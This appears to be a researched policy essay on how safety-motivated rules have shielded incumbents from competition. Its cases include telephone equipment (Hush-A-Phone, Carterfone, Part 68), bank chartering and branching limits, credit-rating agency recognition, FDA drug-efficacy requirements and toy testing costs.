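From 1921 the Hush-A-Phone Corporation sold a cup-like device that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the user. Customers bought more than 125,000 of them. AT&T warned sellers and users that its tariff prohibited the device, and some distributors stopped selling it. Hush-A-Phone complained to the FCC in December 1948 and waited seven years for a final decision.

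The FCC agreed that the cup did no physical damage to the telephone companies' facilities. But it upheld the ban because a person who sealed the cup against the face sounded quieter and somewhat distorted to the listener, which the FCC called a "public detriment".

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). Judge David Bazelon pointed out that the muffled sound affected only the two people on the call. AT&T accepted that customers could get privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which distorted the voice at least as much. Bazelon wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, he also criticized the procedure, which let AT&T sell a device until the FCC ordered it to stop but made a competitor wait for the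 FCC's permission to start.

Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, describes 1956 as an important turning point in telecommunications history, but AT&T conceded little at first. In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its workers, its facilities or other users. AT&T's new tariff still barred devices that made a direct electrical connection to its equipment, and devices that linked a telephone line to any other communications system.

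### The Carterfone

The Texas inventor Thomas Carter sold a device called the Carterfone, which let people with two-way mobile radios talk to people on ordinary telephones. An operator at the radio's base station placed a telephone handset in the device's cradle. The Carterfone passed the conversation between radio and handset without a direct electrical connection, and switched on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, although AT&T told its customers that the tariff prohibited them. He filed an antitrust suit, and the court referred the question of the tariff to the FCC.

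By then the FCC was less willing to take AT&T's word. Bernard Strassburg, the official in charge of telephone regulation, required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, according to the historian Peter Temin. In 1967 an FCC hearing examiner found that the device did no material harm, but he still thought a general ban on outside equipment was reasonable because a mistake might seriously damage the country's communications.

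The FCC went further in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It struck down the whole ban because it prohibited harmless devices along with harmful ones and discriminated in favor of AT&T's own equipment. AT&T had warned that independent manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered that telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed. Customers would have to modify or stop using equipment that no longer complied. Telephone companies could still block devices that actually caused harm.

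### A protective device rented from AT&T

In October 1968 AT&T filed a tariff instead of publishing standards. The tariff required a "protective connecting arrangement" between the telephone line and any equipment bought from someone else. AT&T supplied, installed and maintained this device, and the customer paid for it. The device usually included a unit for dialing, even if the customer's own equipment could already dial. The FCC let the tariff take effect but said explicitly that this was not approval.

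A household that bought its own telephone would have paid AT&T about $6 a month for the device, when it could have rented a telephone from AT&T for about $1.25 a month. Litton, which began selling business telephone systems in 1971, claimed that the requirement added 18 to 35 percent to its customers' costs for small systems and 8 to 20 percent for large ones. AT&T's own equipment did not need the device. Two Atlanta hotels used the same brand of switchboard, but only the one that had bought it directly from the manufacturer had to have the device. The requirement raised rivals' costs much as Salop and Scheffman later described.

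Litton left the market in 1974 and sued. The Second Circuit's *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) reviews the evidence, which included a report by an AT&T task force from early 1968, before the company filed the tariff. The task force had rejected a protective device as a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment, and recommended technical standards. In 1972 an AT&T executive called the device the "last hardware barrier" between the company and unlimited competition. The jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith when it filed the tariff and when it later opposed certification standards. It awarded Litton about $92 million, which was tripled by law.

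AT&T had some reasonable arguments. It said it had feared antitrust suits if it judged competitors' products itself, and that good equipment could still cause trouble if installed badly. Several state regulators also supported the device. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal, and the appeals court had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Litton. Still, the internal documents are direct evidence of intent, which most accusations of capture lack. However, AT&T was defending its own tariff, which the FCC had not approved.

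### Which harms were real

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the technical dispute. The Academy appointed a panel of 15, including executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories and engineers from Xerox, Univac and other organizations. The panel's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful and that AT&T's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. Its chapter *Transmission and Protection Considerations* explains how most of the harms could arise.

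| Harm | How a customer's equipment could cause it | Who would suffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excess signal power | It transmits too strongly | Other callers, who hear noise or stray conversations |
| Dangerous voltage | A fault lets household current onto the telephone line | Repair workers, who handled the wires barehanded |
| Unbalanced line | A fault grounds one of the line's two wires | Callers on neighboring lines in the same cable |
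| False control signals | It produces tones like those the network uses to control calls | Callers and the telephone company, through cut-off calls and wrong bills |

AT&T's tariff limited the average signal reaching its local exchange to 12 decibels below one milliwatt, or about 0.06 milliwatts. People talking on the telephone had no reason to exceed that limit, but someone sending computer data could reduce errors by transmitting a stronger signal, degrading service for other users. An unbalanced line could be just as disruptive. Grounding one wire increased the power of the interference between lines by 20 decibels, or a hundredfold, and the owner of the faulty equipment might not notice.

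The panel thought the network could be protected either by AT&T's protective device or by a properly authorized set of standards, with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. It saw no technical reason why either should significantly restrict innovation. Because the choice between them depended on economics, the panel left it to the FCC. AT&T later cited the report in support of its device, although the panel had not preferred the device to certification.

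The panel showed that outside equipment could do harm, but not how often it did. In 1973 AT&T told the FCC that private lines between cities had at least 50 percent more trouble reports when they used customers' own equipment, and that 8.5 percent of customers with their own data transmitters exceeded the power limit. An association of state regulators and 17 state commissions studied 1,523 cases of trouble and concluded that customers' equipment had reduced the quality of service. The FCC replied five weeks later that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies', according to the History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

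A trouble report might only mean that a customer's own telephone had stopped working. The figure for overpowered transmitters is stronger evidence because those did affect other people, but a fair test would also need the figure for AT&T's own transmitters. As late as 1983, the Second Circuit noted that nobody had ever proved that a competitor's equipment harmed the network. This lack of proof is not conclusive, because the protective devices may have prevented some harm, but the FCC had found in 1975 that various users had long connected outside equipment without the device and that nobody had demonstrated any resulting harm.

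### Registration under Part 68

Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine powered by four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a protective device. The FCC had assumed the machine was harmless, but it had a design fault that could have caused harm in some circumstances. AT&T and Phonemate settled the matter by putting protective circuitry inside each machine. This meant that manufacturers could build the protection into their products, so customers would not have to rent it.

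In late 1975 the FCC adopted this approach for most equipment in Part 68 of its rules. A manufacturer had to show that a model met published technical limits and register it with the FCC. Telephone companies then had to let customers connect that model directly. The limits covered four kinds of harm: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, billing errors, and worse service for people other than those on the call. For example, the FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations* allowed no more than 70 volts on the telephone connection for longer than a second, even if the equipment failed. The rules did not generally require a telephone to sound good or last long, since a bad telephone mainly affected the person who had bought it.

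Many of the technical limits came from the telephone companies' own internal standards, but any manufacturer could now read them, and the FCC now decided whether a product complied. The rules also applied to the telephone companies' equipment, although the FCC exempted almost everything they already had in use. Unregistered products could still connect through a protective device.

The rules and procedures ran to 112 pages, so registration took some effort. But a manufacturer had to register each model only once, however many units it sold, and the FCC simplified the process in ways that the telephone companies estimated would save $250 million. In 1976 the FCC extended registration to business systems that contained special protective circuitry, and in 1978 it dropped the circuitry requirement.

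Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the program in court. They argued that the companies charged extra for advanced equipment to keep household service cheap, much as airlines had said that busy routes paid for quiet ones. The Fourth Circuit upheld the program in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The majority thought the companies were trying to preserve their "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers. It noted that the companies had not shown a loss of equipment sales since 1969, and that the FCC had promised relief to any company that could prove serious financial injury. Judge Emory Widener, in dissent, thought the FCC should have studied the effect on household bills before acting. In 1978 the FCC also declined to adopt an industry proposal that every basic telephone line include one company-owned telephone.

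### Entry, prices and new products

Before Part 68, telephone companies offered households virtually no equipment except the basic telephone. By 1992 people could buy telephone equipment in discount stores, as Bernt, Kruse and Landsbergen (1992) observed in a study for state regulators. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) credits the rules with a competitive market, lower prices and many new products, including computer modems and equipment for people with disabilities. Early home modems often had a cradle for the telephone handset, like the Carterfone, but the Hayes Smartmodem of 1981 plugged straight into the line.

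The FCC was judging its own program, and it did not estimate what prices would have been without the rules. Electronics became much cheaper in these years, which would have lowered prices anyway. From 1983 the FCC also required AT&T to sell new equipment separately from telephone service, and the Bell System was broken up in 1984. These overlapping changes make it hard to say how much of the fall in prices came from Part 68.

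There is better evidence that the rules let new companies into the market. Nobody could profitably sell home telephones to customers who had to pay AT&T $6 a month to use them, and registration removed that charge. The business market had started to open earlier. By its own figures, Litton was making almost a quarter of all sales by AT&T's competitors within a year and a half of deciding to enter. This was due in large part to the Carterfone decision, which allowed companies like Litton to compete even while the protective device was still required.

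The FCC's review does not describe a surge in damage to the network after 1977. In 2000 the FCC proposed to reduce its own role, which it is unlikely to have done if registered telephones had been injuring workers or disrupting calls. This evidence is indirect, and a comparison of fault rates before and after registration would be more convincing.

### Private certification

The FCC originally wrote the limits and checked products itself because few people outside the telephone companies understood how equipment affected the network. By the late 1990s private laboratories and standards organizations had that expertise, and the FCC's rules were falling behind the technology. The agency could change a technical limit only through a formal rulemaking, so manufacturers of some new products, including equipment for high-speed internet over telephone lines, needed waivers.

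In 1999 the FCC began letting private certification bodies approve equipment as an alternative to applying to the agency. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) then transferred approval and the writing of technical limits to private organizations. An industry body, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, now publishes the limits and keeps a database of approved products. Such a body could favor established manufacturers, so anyone who objects to a limit can ask the FCC to review it. Telephone companies must still connect any equipment that complies.

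## Stability rules that limited competition: banks and credit-rating agencies

A bank failure can hurt people who never dealt with the bank. Banks make long loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $92 million. It can pay everyone if its borrowers have time to repay. But if all the depositors want their money at once, it has to sell the loans quickly. If they sell at a 10 percent discount, the bank gets $81 million, which leaves it $1 million short, and the last depositors in line lose money. Depositors therefore have a reason to run even on a sound bank if they think others might. The forced sales also lower the value of other banks' loans, and local businesses lose their source of credit.

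In 1921 the United States had about 30,000 banks, many of them in small farm towns. Hundreds failed each year even before the Depression, and about 9,000 failed between 1930 and 1933. Many officials blamed the failures on "overbanking". They thought too many banks were competing for too little business, so banks paid too much for deposits and made bad loans to cover the cost. In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance, which removed most depositors' reason to join a bank run but left the government exposed to banks' losses. Congress also banned interest on checking accounts, let regulators cap rates on savings accounts, and made it harder to open a bank.

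### The chartering test of 1935

A bank's founders could apply for a charter to either their state or the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, so founders refused by one could try the other. The Banking Act of 1935 reduced that choice by setting conditions for deposit insurance, without which a new bank would struggle to attract customers. Federal regulators had to consider the bank's capital, management, and earnings prospects, as well as the "convenience and needs" of the community.

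A bank's capital and management directly affect its safety. The needs factor resembled the test for new airline routes. The earnings factor could also limit competition, because a new bank's prospects look worse in a town that other banks already serve well.

In "Entry in Commercial Banking" (1965), Sam Peltzman compared entry before and after the act and concluded that regulation had cut the rate of new bank formation by at least half. The raw figures are consistent with that estimate. New and reopened banks averaged about 1.7 percent of existing banks a year from 1921 to 1935, excluding the chaotic years 1933 and 1934, and about 0.7 percent from 1936 to 1962. However, Peltzman held bank profits constant, even though restricting entry can itself raise profits. Linda and Franklin Edwards reworked his data in 1974 and concluded that he had overstated the effect, but that the restrictions had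 still reduced entry substantially. Depression and war would also have discouraged some people from founding banks under any law.

The test's effect depended heavily on who applied it. James Saxon, who became comptroller in November 1961, granted charters more freely than his predecessors. Entry jumped, fell back by 1966 and then climbed again. From 1962 to 1983 the average entry rate was about the same as before 1935, although the needs factor was still law.

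### Who defended the limits on branches

States also restricted where a bank could open offices. In *What Drives Deregulation?*, Kroszner and Strahan trace many of these limits to state budgets in the early nineteenth century, when a dozen states got more than 10 percent of their revenue from banks. A state could collect more from banks that had local monopolies. It received no charter fees from banks based elsewhere, so it kept them out. Some states passed "unit banking" laws, which allowed each bank only one office.

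*The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, by Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan, reports that as late as 1975 only 14 states allowed banks to open branches statewide, and 12 allowed no branches at all. Pennsylvania, which was typical of the remaining states, let banks open branches only in their home county and neighboring counties until 1982.

Small banks were the main defenders of these rules, which sheltered them from larger and more efficient competitors. In Yandle's terms they were bootleggers, but they also took the Baptists' role by making a political argument, that branching would concentrate financial power. In 1939 the secretary of the Independent Bankers Association told Congress that branching would bring in a foreign system, "monopolistic, undemocratic and with tinges of fascism".

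States dropped the limits at different times, which let Kroszner and Strahan test whose interests mattered. They followed the 39 states that still restricted branching in 1970 and estimated the chance that a state that had not yet let banks turn acquired banks into branches would do so in a given year. By 1992, 36 of the 39 had allowed this. The rules did more damage where small, sheltered banks held more of the market, so we would expect legislators to have acted sooner there if they wanted to help the public and later if they wanted to help small banks.

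In the model, the time until deregulation, T, depends on a state's characteristics, x:

ln T = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

A state where small banks' share of bank assets was one standard deviation higher waited about 30 percent longer, or about 4.7 years given the average wait of 15.8 years. The 30 percent figure is the estimated coefficient on that share, 6.48, multiplied by its standard deviation of about 0.05 (roughly 0.3).

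| One standard deviation more of | Deregulation came | Would concern for the public explain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small banks' share of bank assets | 4.7 years later | No, it predicts the opposite |
| Small banks' capital, relative to large banks' | 2.4 years later | Possibly, since weak banks risk costly failures |
| Insurance companies' economic weight, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years later | No, it predicts the opposite |
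| Small firms, which depend on banks for credit | About 3 years earlier | Yes |
| Democratic control of state government | About 2 years later | No clear prediction |

The insurance result is the less robust of the two that count against the public-interest account, because it disappeared when Kroszner and Strahan controlled for regional differences. The effect of small banks remained. The same interests also helped predict how House members voted on the 1994 law that opened most of the country to interstate branching.

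This protected small incumbents against large ones, as did the oil quotas that favored small refineries. The protection weakened as cash machines and money-market funds gave depositors alternatives to the bank in town and better information made it easier to lend from a distance. These changes made small banks' local monopolies less valuable to defend and gave large banks more to gain.

### Lending and growth after the limits ended

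Jayaratne and Strahan (1996), in *The Finance-Growth Nexus*, found that state economies grew faster once banks could branch within the state, and attributed this to better lending rather than more lending. Annual growth in personal income per head rose by about half a percentage point, compared with average growth of 1.6 percent over the period. The plausible range for this estimate is wide, from 0.06 to 0.97 points, and the gain in income growth was no longer statistically clear after ten years.

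Their later summary, *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, gives a likely mechanism. The old rules had apparently kept well-run banks from taking business from badly run ones. The more profitable half of the industry gained 8.5 percentage points of market share in the six years around deregulation, compared with 1.8 points in the six years before. They estimated that banks would have written off 1.2 percent of their loans each year if every state had kept its limits, and 0.6 percent if every state had allowed branching, though some of their other methods gave a much smaller drop. Average loan rates would have been 11.5 percent with the limits and 11.1 percent with branching. The interest paid to depositors did not change.

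Jayaratne and Strahan thought it unlikely that states deregulated because they expected a boom, since lending did not surge and growth did not pick up beforehand. But Rocco Huang's "Evaluating the Real Effect of Bank Branching Deregulation" (2008) found weaker results when it compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders. Growth clearly accelerated in only 5 of 23 cases. The evidence that branching improved banks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made whole states richer.

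### Whether protected profits made banks safer

Limits on competition might still have been worth their cost if they prevented failures. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested one reason to think so. Suppose that an insured bank can make a loan with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $40 million. On average the loan loses $10 million. But if it fails, the owners lose only their own capital, C, and the value of the bank's future profits, V, while the deposit insurer pays the rest. In millions of dollars, the owners' expected gain is

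½ × 20 − ½ × (C + V)

which is positive whenever C + V is less than 20. With $5 million of capital, owners whose future profits are worth $18 million will refuse the loan, but owners whose future profits are worth only $10 million will make it. More competition lowers V, so it can turn a cautious bank into a gambler.

The 1988 version of Keeley's paper covers 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that companies with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors thought them less likely to fail. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters and so contributed to the failures of the 1980s. Jayaratne and Strahan accept that banks may have taken more risks after the geographic limits ended, but attribute the lower loan losses to better screening of borrowers.

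The economist Charles Calomiris argued that branching limits had made American banks fragile. A bank with one office in a wheat town lends mostly to people who depend on wheat, so one bad harvest can make it fail. A bank with branches in many places can offset losses in one with profits in another. Canada's banks had branches across the country, and none of them failed in the Depression. Spreading risk seems to have helped later, too. *The Real Effects of U.S. Banking Deregulation* (Strahan 2002) reports that once banks could operate across state lines, a state's economy suffered less when its own banks lost capital.

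Keeley and Calomiris could both be right, because they were criticizing different things. Canada had only about ten banks, and they had little to fear from newcomers, so its record is evidence for branching but not for the safety of free entry. In a unit-banking state, by contrast, banks had local monopolies but were undiversified. By Keeley's logic, the gamble can also be deterred without protecting banks from competition. In the example, raising the owners' capital above $20 million deters it even if the charter is worth nothing. But a founder has to raise that capital before opening, so replacing entry limits with a capital requirement may create another barrier to entry.

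### The shortage of new banks since 2010

Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, report that an average of 185 new banks opened each year from 1960 to 2006, and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Many bankers blamed the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. They found it harder to estimate how much regulation alone would have reduced new bank openings.

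Low interest rates were probably not the main cause of the decline in new banks, because few opened even after rates rose. The Federal Reserve's main rate went above 5 percent in 2023, and only nine banks opened that year. Jones and colleagues give the largest role to technology, because online banking lets an established bank serve a town without opening an office there. Regulation also mattered in their model, which estimates that under 2023 conditions, a substantial cut in both capital requirements and the general volume of regulation (one standard deviation each) would add about 13 new banks a year.

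That estimate rests on rough measures. Jones and colleagues used spending on information technology to represent technological change, but that spending has risen for decades alongside many other things that might discourage new banks. They measured regulation partly by the length of the *Federal Register*, which covers rules for the whole economy. Neither measure can capture how willing regulators were to approve new banks.

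Recent applications suggest that regulators' willingness to approve new banks matters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) approved no new national banks in 2012, 2014 or 2015, according to its *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). It received one application in 2024 and 18 in 2025. In 2026, it had received 22 applications and issued 14 approvals by early August. In an OCC news release (2026), Comptroller Jonathan Gould accuses earlier regulators of signaling for more than a decade that applicants "need not apply". Gould had an interest in blaming his predecessors, but applications rose too quickly for technology or demographics to explain the increase.

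Most of the 2025 applicants wanted trust charters. These do not allow a company to take deposits or make loans, according to Banking Dive. The revival of ordinary banking is much smaller. S&P Global (2026) counts four new community banks by mid-2026, compared with three in all of 2025, and lists high capital requirements among the main deterrents. In August, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, announced a two-phase review for applicants. *Bank Charter Update* (2026), published by Skadden, a law firm that advises applicants, warns that they must still show experienced management and credible funding when they file.

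### How rating agencies became official judges

Financial regulators have also relied on private companies to judge risk, as regulators would under some proposals for AI verification bodies. A credit-rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. From 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in "recognized rating manuals". In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let securities firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", so that firms could not rely on a generous grade from an obscure agency.

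The SEC immediately recognized the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Other agencies could publish ratings, but those ratings did not help a buyer satisfy the rules. Recognition was formally a certification, but it came to work more like a license as other regulators adopted the same list.

Lawrence White recounts in "The Credit Rating Agencies" (2010) that the SEC never formally adopted criteria for recognizing rating agencies. Its staff decided case by case, looking mainly at whether investors already relied on an agency. A new agency therefore needed a national reputation to be recognized, even though recognition would have helped it build that reputation. The SEC recognized only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000. The SEC then recognized DBRS, a Canadian agency, in 2003 and A.M.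 Best, an insurance specialist, in 2005.

### Paying for one's own grade

Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual without paying, and issuers increasingly needed a rating to sell their bonds. The change gave agencies a reason to please the companies they graded.

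In "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie measured how charging issuers instead of investors affected ratings. For a few years in the 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and S&P gave lower grades to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose to match Moody's.

An agency that graded thousands of companies could risk offending one of them. But a few investment banks arranged most mortgage-backed securities, and they could take their business to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83 percent of the mortgage securities given that grade that year were later downgraded.

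More competition might not have helped. "How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?" (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Keeley's argument about banks may apply here, since an agency with secure profits has more to lose by ruining its reputation. But secure profits did not guarantee good ratings. In 2001, when the SEC recognized only three agencies, Moody's and S&P rated the energy company Enron a sound investment until four days before it went bankrupt.

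### More recognized agencies, similar market shares

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the unpublished test with registration. An agency generally needed three years of experience and statements from ten large investors who used its ratings, and the SEC had 90 days to approve an application or begin proceedings to refuse it. The act also barred the SEC from regulating how agencies reached their ratings. It took effect in 2007, too late to affect most of the mortgage ratings that failed.

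More agencies entered the market. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists registrations from September 2007 to January 2026, and Inside Mortgage Finance counts nine recognized agencies in 2012. But the largest agencies' share of ratings fell only from 98.8 percent in 2007 to 96.5 percent in 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication. In SEC reports from the early 2020s, S&P had about half of all outstanding ratings, Moody's had about a third, and those two and Fitch together still had well over 90 percent. Most of these ratings are of government bonds. Smaller agencies have gained more market share in asset-backed securities, bonds repaid from pools of loans.

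Private rules help keep the largest agencies dominant. An opinion article in Open Banker notes that many pension and mutual funds may buy only bonds rated by S&P or Moody's, and that some bond indexes also exclude smaller agencies. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules, but it left investors free to name the agencies they trusted. Investors had some reason for caution. According to Carrier Management, SEC examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that four smaller agencies had failed to keep their analysts separate from sales staff.

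Egan-Jones, a small agency that originally charged investors instead of issuers, registered in December 2007. The SEC later banned it from rating government debt and asset-backed securities, and in October 2025 Egan-Jones applied to resume. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC doubted whether the firm had the money and management to produce reliable ratings. Egan-Jones (2026) says the SEC turned it down on August 12 and it expects to address the concerns. The refusal kept a competitor out of two markets that larger agencies dominate, but under the 2006 act Egan-Jones got a stated objection, a hearing and a deadline.

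## Compliance costs and exemptions for existing firms

Most safety rules require a test, a filter or a set of records, and any firm that complies may sell. They do not limit the number of sellers or make entry depend on whether the public needs another one. These rules can still favor incumbents, because complying may cost a small firm as much as a large one, or because the law exempts existing plants and products.

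### The break-even point

Suppose a rule makes every firm spend a fixed sum, F, on tests before it may sell a product. The product sells for a price p, and each unit costs c to make. To recover the cost of the tests, a firm has to sell

F/(p − c)

units. If F is $2 million and the firm earns $20 on each unit, that comes to 100,000 units.

| Units the firm sells | Cost of the tests per unit | What remains of the $20 margin |
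| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000,000 | $1 | $19 |
| 100,000 | $20 | Nothing |
| 40,000 | $50 | A loss of $30 |

The smallest firm cannot charge $50 more, because its customers can buy from a rival that needs to charge only $1 more. The rule also deters entrants after every incumbent has paid in full. An incumbent cannot get its $2 million back, so it will keep selling at any price above c. An entrant will start only if it expects to sell at least 100,000 units.

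Waiting for permission adds to the cost. A firm that spends F and then waits T years before its first sale also has to earn a return on that money. If its investors expect a yearly return of r, the break-even point becomes

F(1 + r)^T/(p − c)

With a two-year wait, an established company whose investors expect an 8 percent return has to sell about 117,000 units, while a start-up whose investors expect 30 percent has to sell 169,000. If the start-up has no other product and spends $1 million a year on rent and salaries while it waits, it has to sell at least another 100,000.

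Tests can also be poor value for a small firm's own customers. If they prevent an average of $5 of harm per unit, they prevent $10 million of harm when a firm sells two million units but only $200,000 when it sells 40,000. Exempting the small firm would then save far more than the $200,000 of harm it would allow.

### Proof that a drug works

Before 1962, an American drug company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object within a fixed period of up to 180 days. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices, wanted companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. His bill might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. According to the FDA's *Creating a Mandate for Drug Safety, Lacking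 a Mandate for Drug Efficacy*, its reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide under the old law, but the company seeking approval had already distributed it to nearly 20,000 Americans without the FDA's knowledge.

The 1962 amendments required controlled trials to show that a new drug was effective, and barred its sale until the FDA approved it. They also let the FDA supervise the trials. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that the number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

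To check whether something else could explain the fall, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the amendments, based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. His estimate was about 41, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. In a second comparison, the United States had introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

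Fewer new drugs could still have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore estimated what patients gained from new drugs, using the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. For a straight demand curve this gain is

½ × (highest price any buyer would pay − actual price) × quantity

By this measure, one year's new drugs were worth about $52 million annually to buyers before the amendments and $10 million afterward. The $42 million loss would recur every year that people used those drugs, so its present value was about $420 million at a 10 percent interest rate. After allowing for money saved on ineffective drugs and for weaker price competition, he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He left drug safety to a separate study.

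### Whether buyers could tell which drugs worked

Peltzman's estimate depends on how well doctors and patients could judge a drug for themselves. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled them before 1962, they would have abandoned many new drugs after a few years of experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held about 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories a year after launch, and the same share three years later. He concluded that buyers had wasted little money on drugs that did not work.

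The FDA's review seems to contradict him. The 1962 law applied to drugs already on sale as well as new ones, so incumbents could not rely on past approval. Expert panels examined about 3,400 products and found that only 12 percent were effective for everything their makers claimed. By 1984, after more data and many court cases, the FDA had judged ineffective about one-third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962.

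The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Peltzman measured spending on new active ingredients from the last few years before the law, whereas the FDA counted products, including old ones that sold little. Peltzman also largely left out combinations of existing drugs, which made up most new products before 1962 and which medical experts criticized heavily.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021), Carpenter, the political scientist who modeled drug approval, raises a deeper objection to relying on buyers' experience, which is that patients who recover cannot know whether the drug cured them. A drug may therefore keep its market share because it works, or only because nobody has found out that it doesn't. Carpenter also argues that companies run rigorous trials because the FDA can keep them out of a profitable market, and that many would spend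 the money on advertising instead if they could sell a drug without its approval.

On this view, the amendments produced knowledge that Peltzman's calculation left out. A model by Carpenter and colleagues predicts that such knowledge should make people more willing to use new products and quicker to switch to better ones. Peltzman's data from the 1960s suggest the opposite, since new drugs lost market share while their prices relative to older drugs hardly changed. But confidence may take longer than that to build. In Carpenter's more recent example, the FDA approved a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy over the objections of its own advisers, and some insurers refused to pay for it because they doubted that it worked.

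The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument about delay. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Carpenter agrees that the FDA was probably too slow to allow COVID-19 tests. But he warns against rushing vaccines, because surveys in summer 2020 showed that willingness to take one fell by 10 to 15 percentage points as politicians pressed the agency to hurry.

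### Small and large drug companies

The requirement to prove effectiveness burdened smaller drug companies more than the largest ones. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American companies' research productivity with trends in the United Kingdom to avoid attributing a worldwide slowdown in discovery to American rules. Smaller companies suffered what he called "devastating reductions" in productivity. The largest companies' productivity fell only slightly, and they apparently gained more from reduced competition than they lost. The comparison may understate the damage, because many British companies also sold in the United States and had to meet FDA standards there.

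Larger companies also tend to wait less for FDA decisions. Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson of drugs approved in 1990–92, which found faster decisions for companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications. Delay seems to discourage research as well. Using drugs approved between 1999 and 2005, Chorniy and Bailey found that three extra months of FDA review was associated with one fewer drug in development for the same kind of illness. Some of that link may exist because diseases that are hard to treat both slow reviewers and deter companies.

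The drug amendments probably protected incumbents as a side effect. In a 2010 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Carpenter wrote that drug companies had lobbied hard against having to test drugs against a placebo. Marcia Angell, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that companies later clung to placebo trials because they feared the harder test of comparison with existing drugs. In both accounts, the companies wanted the easier test. Peltzman found it difficult to explain the amendments as a disguised cartel, although he thought they had not hurt producers as a group. Thomas's results suggest that an industry average can mislead, because gains at the largest companies may have offset heavy losses at small ones.

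### Toys, lead paint and in-house laboratories

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled about two million toys because of lead paint, and millions more because small magnets could come loose and injure children who swallowed them. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which passed the House by 424 votes to 1. The act lowered the limits on lead and required independent laboratories to test children's products. The toy industry's trade association, which represented Mattel and its main rivals, had supported mandatory testing.

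For makers of wooden toys, the cost of testing mattered more than the lead limit. If testing one model costs $1,000, a company that sells 200,000 toys of that model pays half a cent per toy, while a craftsman who sells 200 pays $5. A craftsman with 30 models pays $30,000 before selling anything. Small toymakers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to ask for relief, pointing out that the recalls had mostly involved large companies and factories in China.

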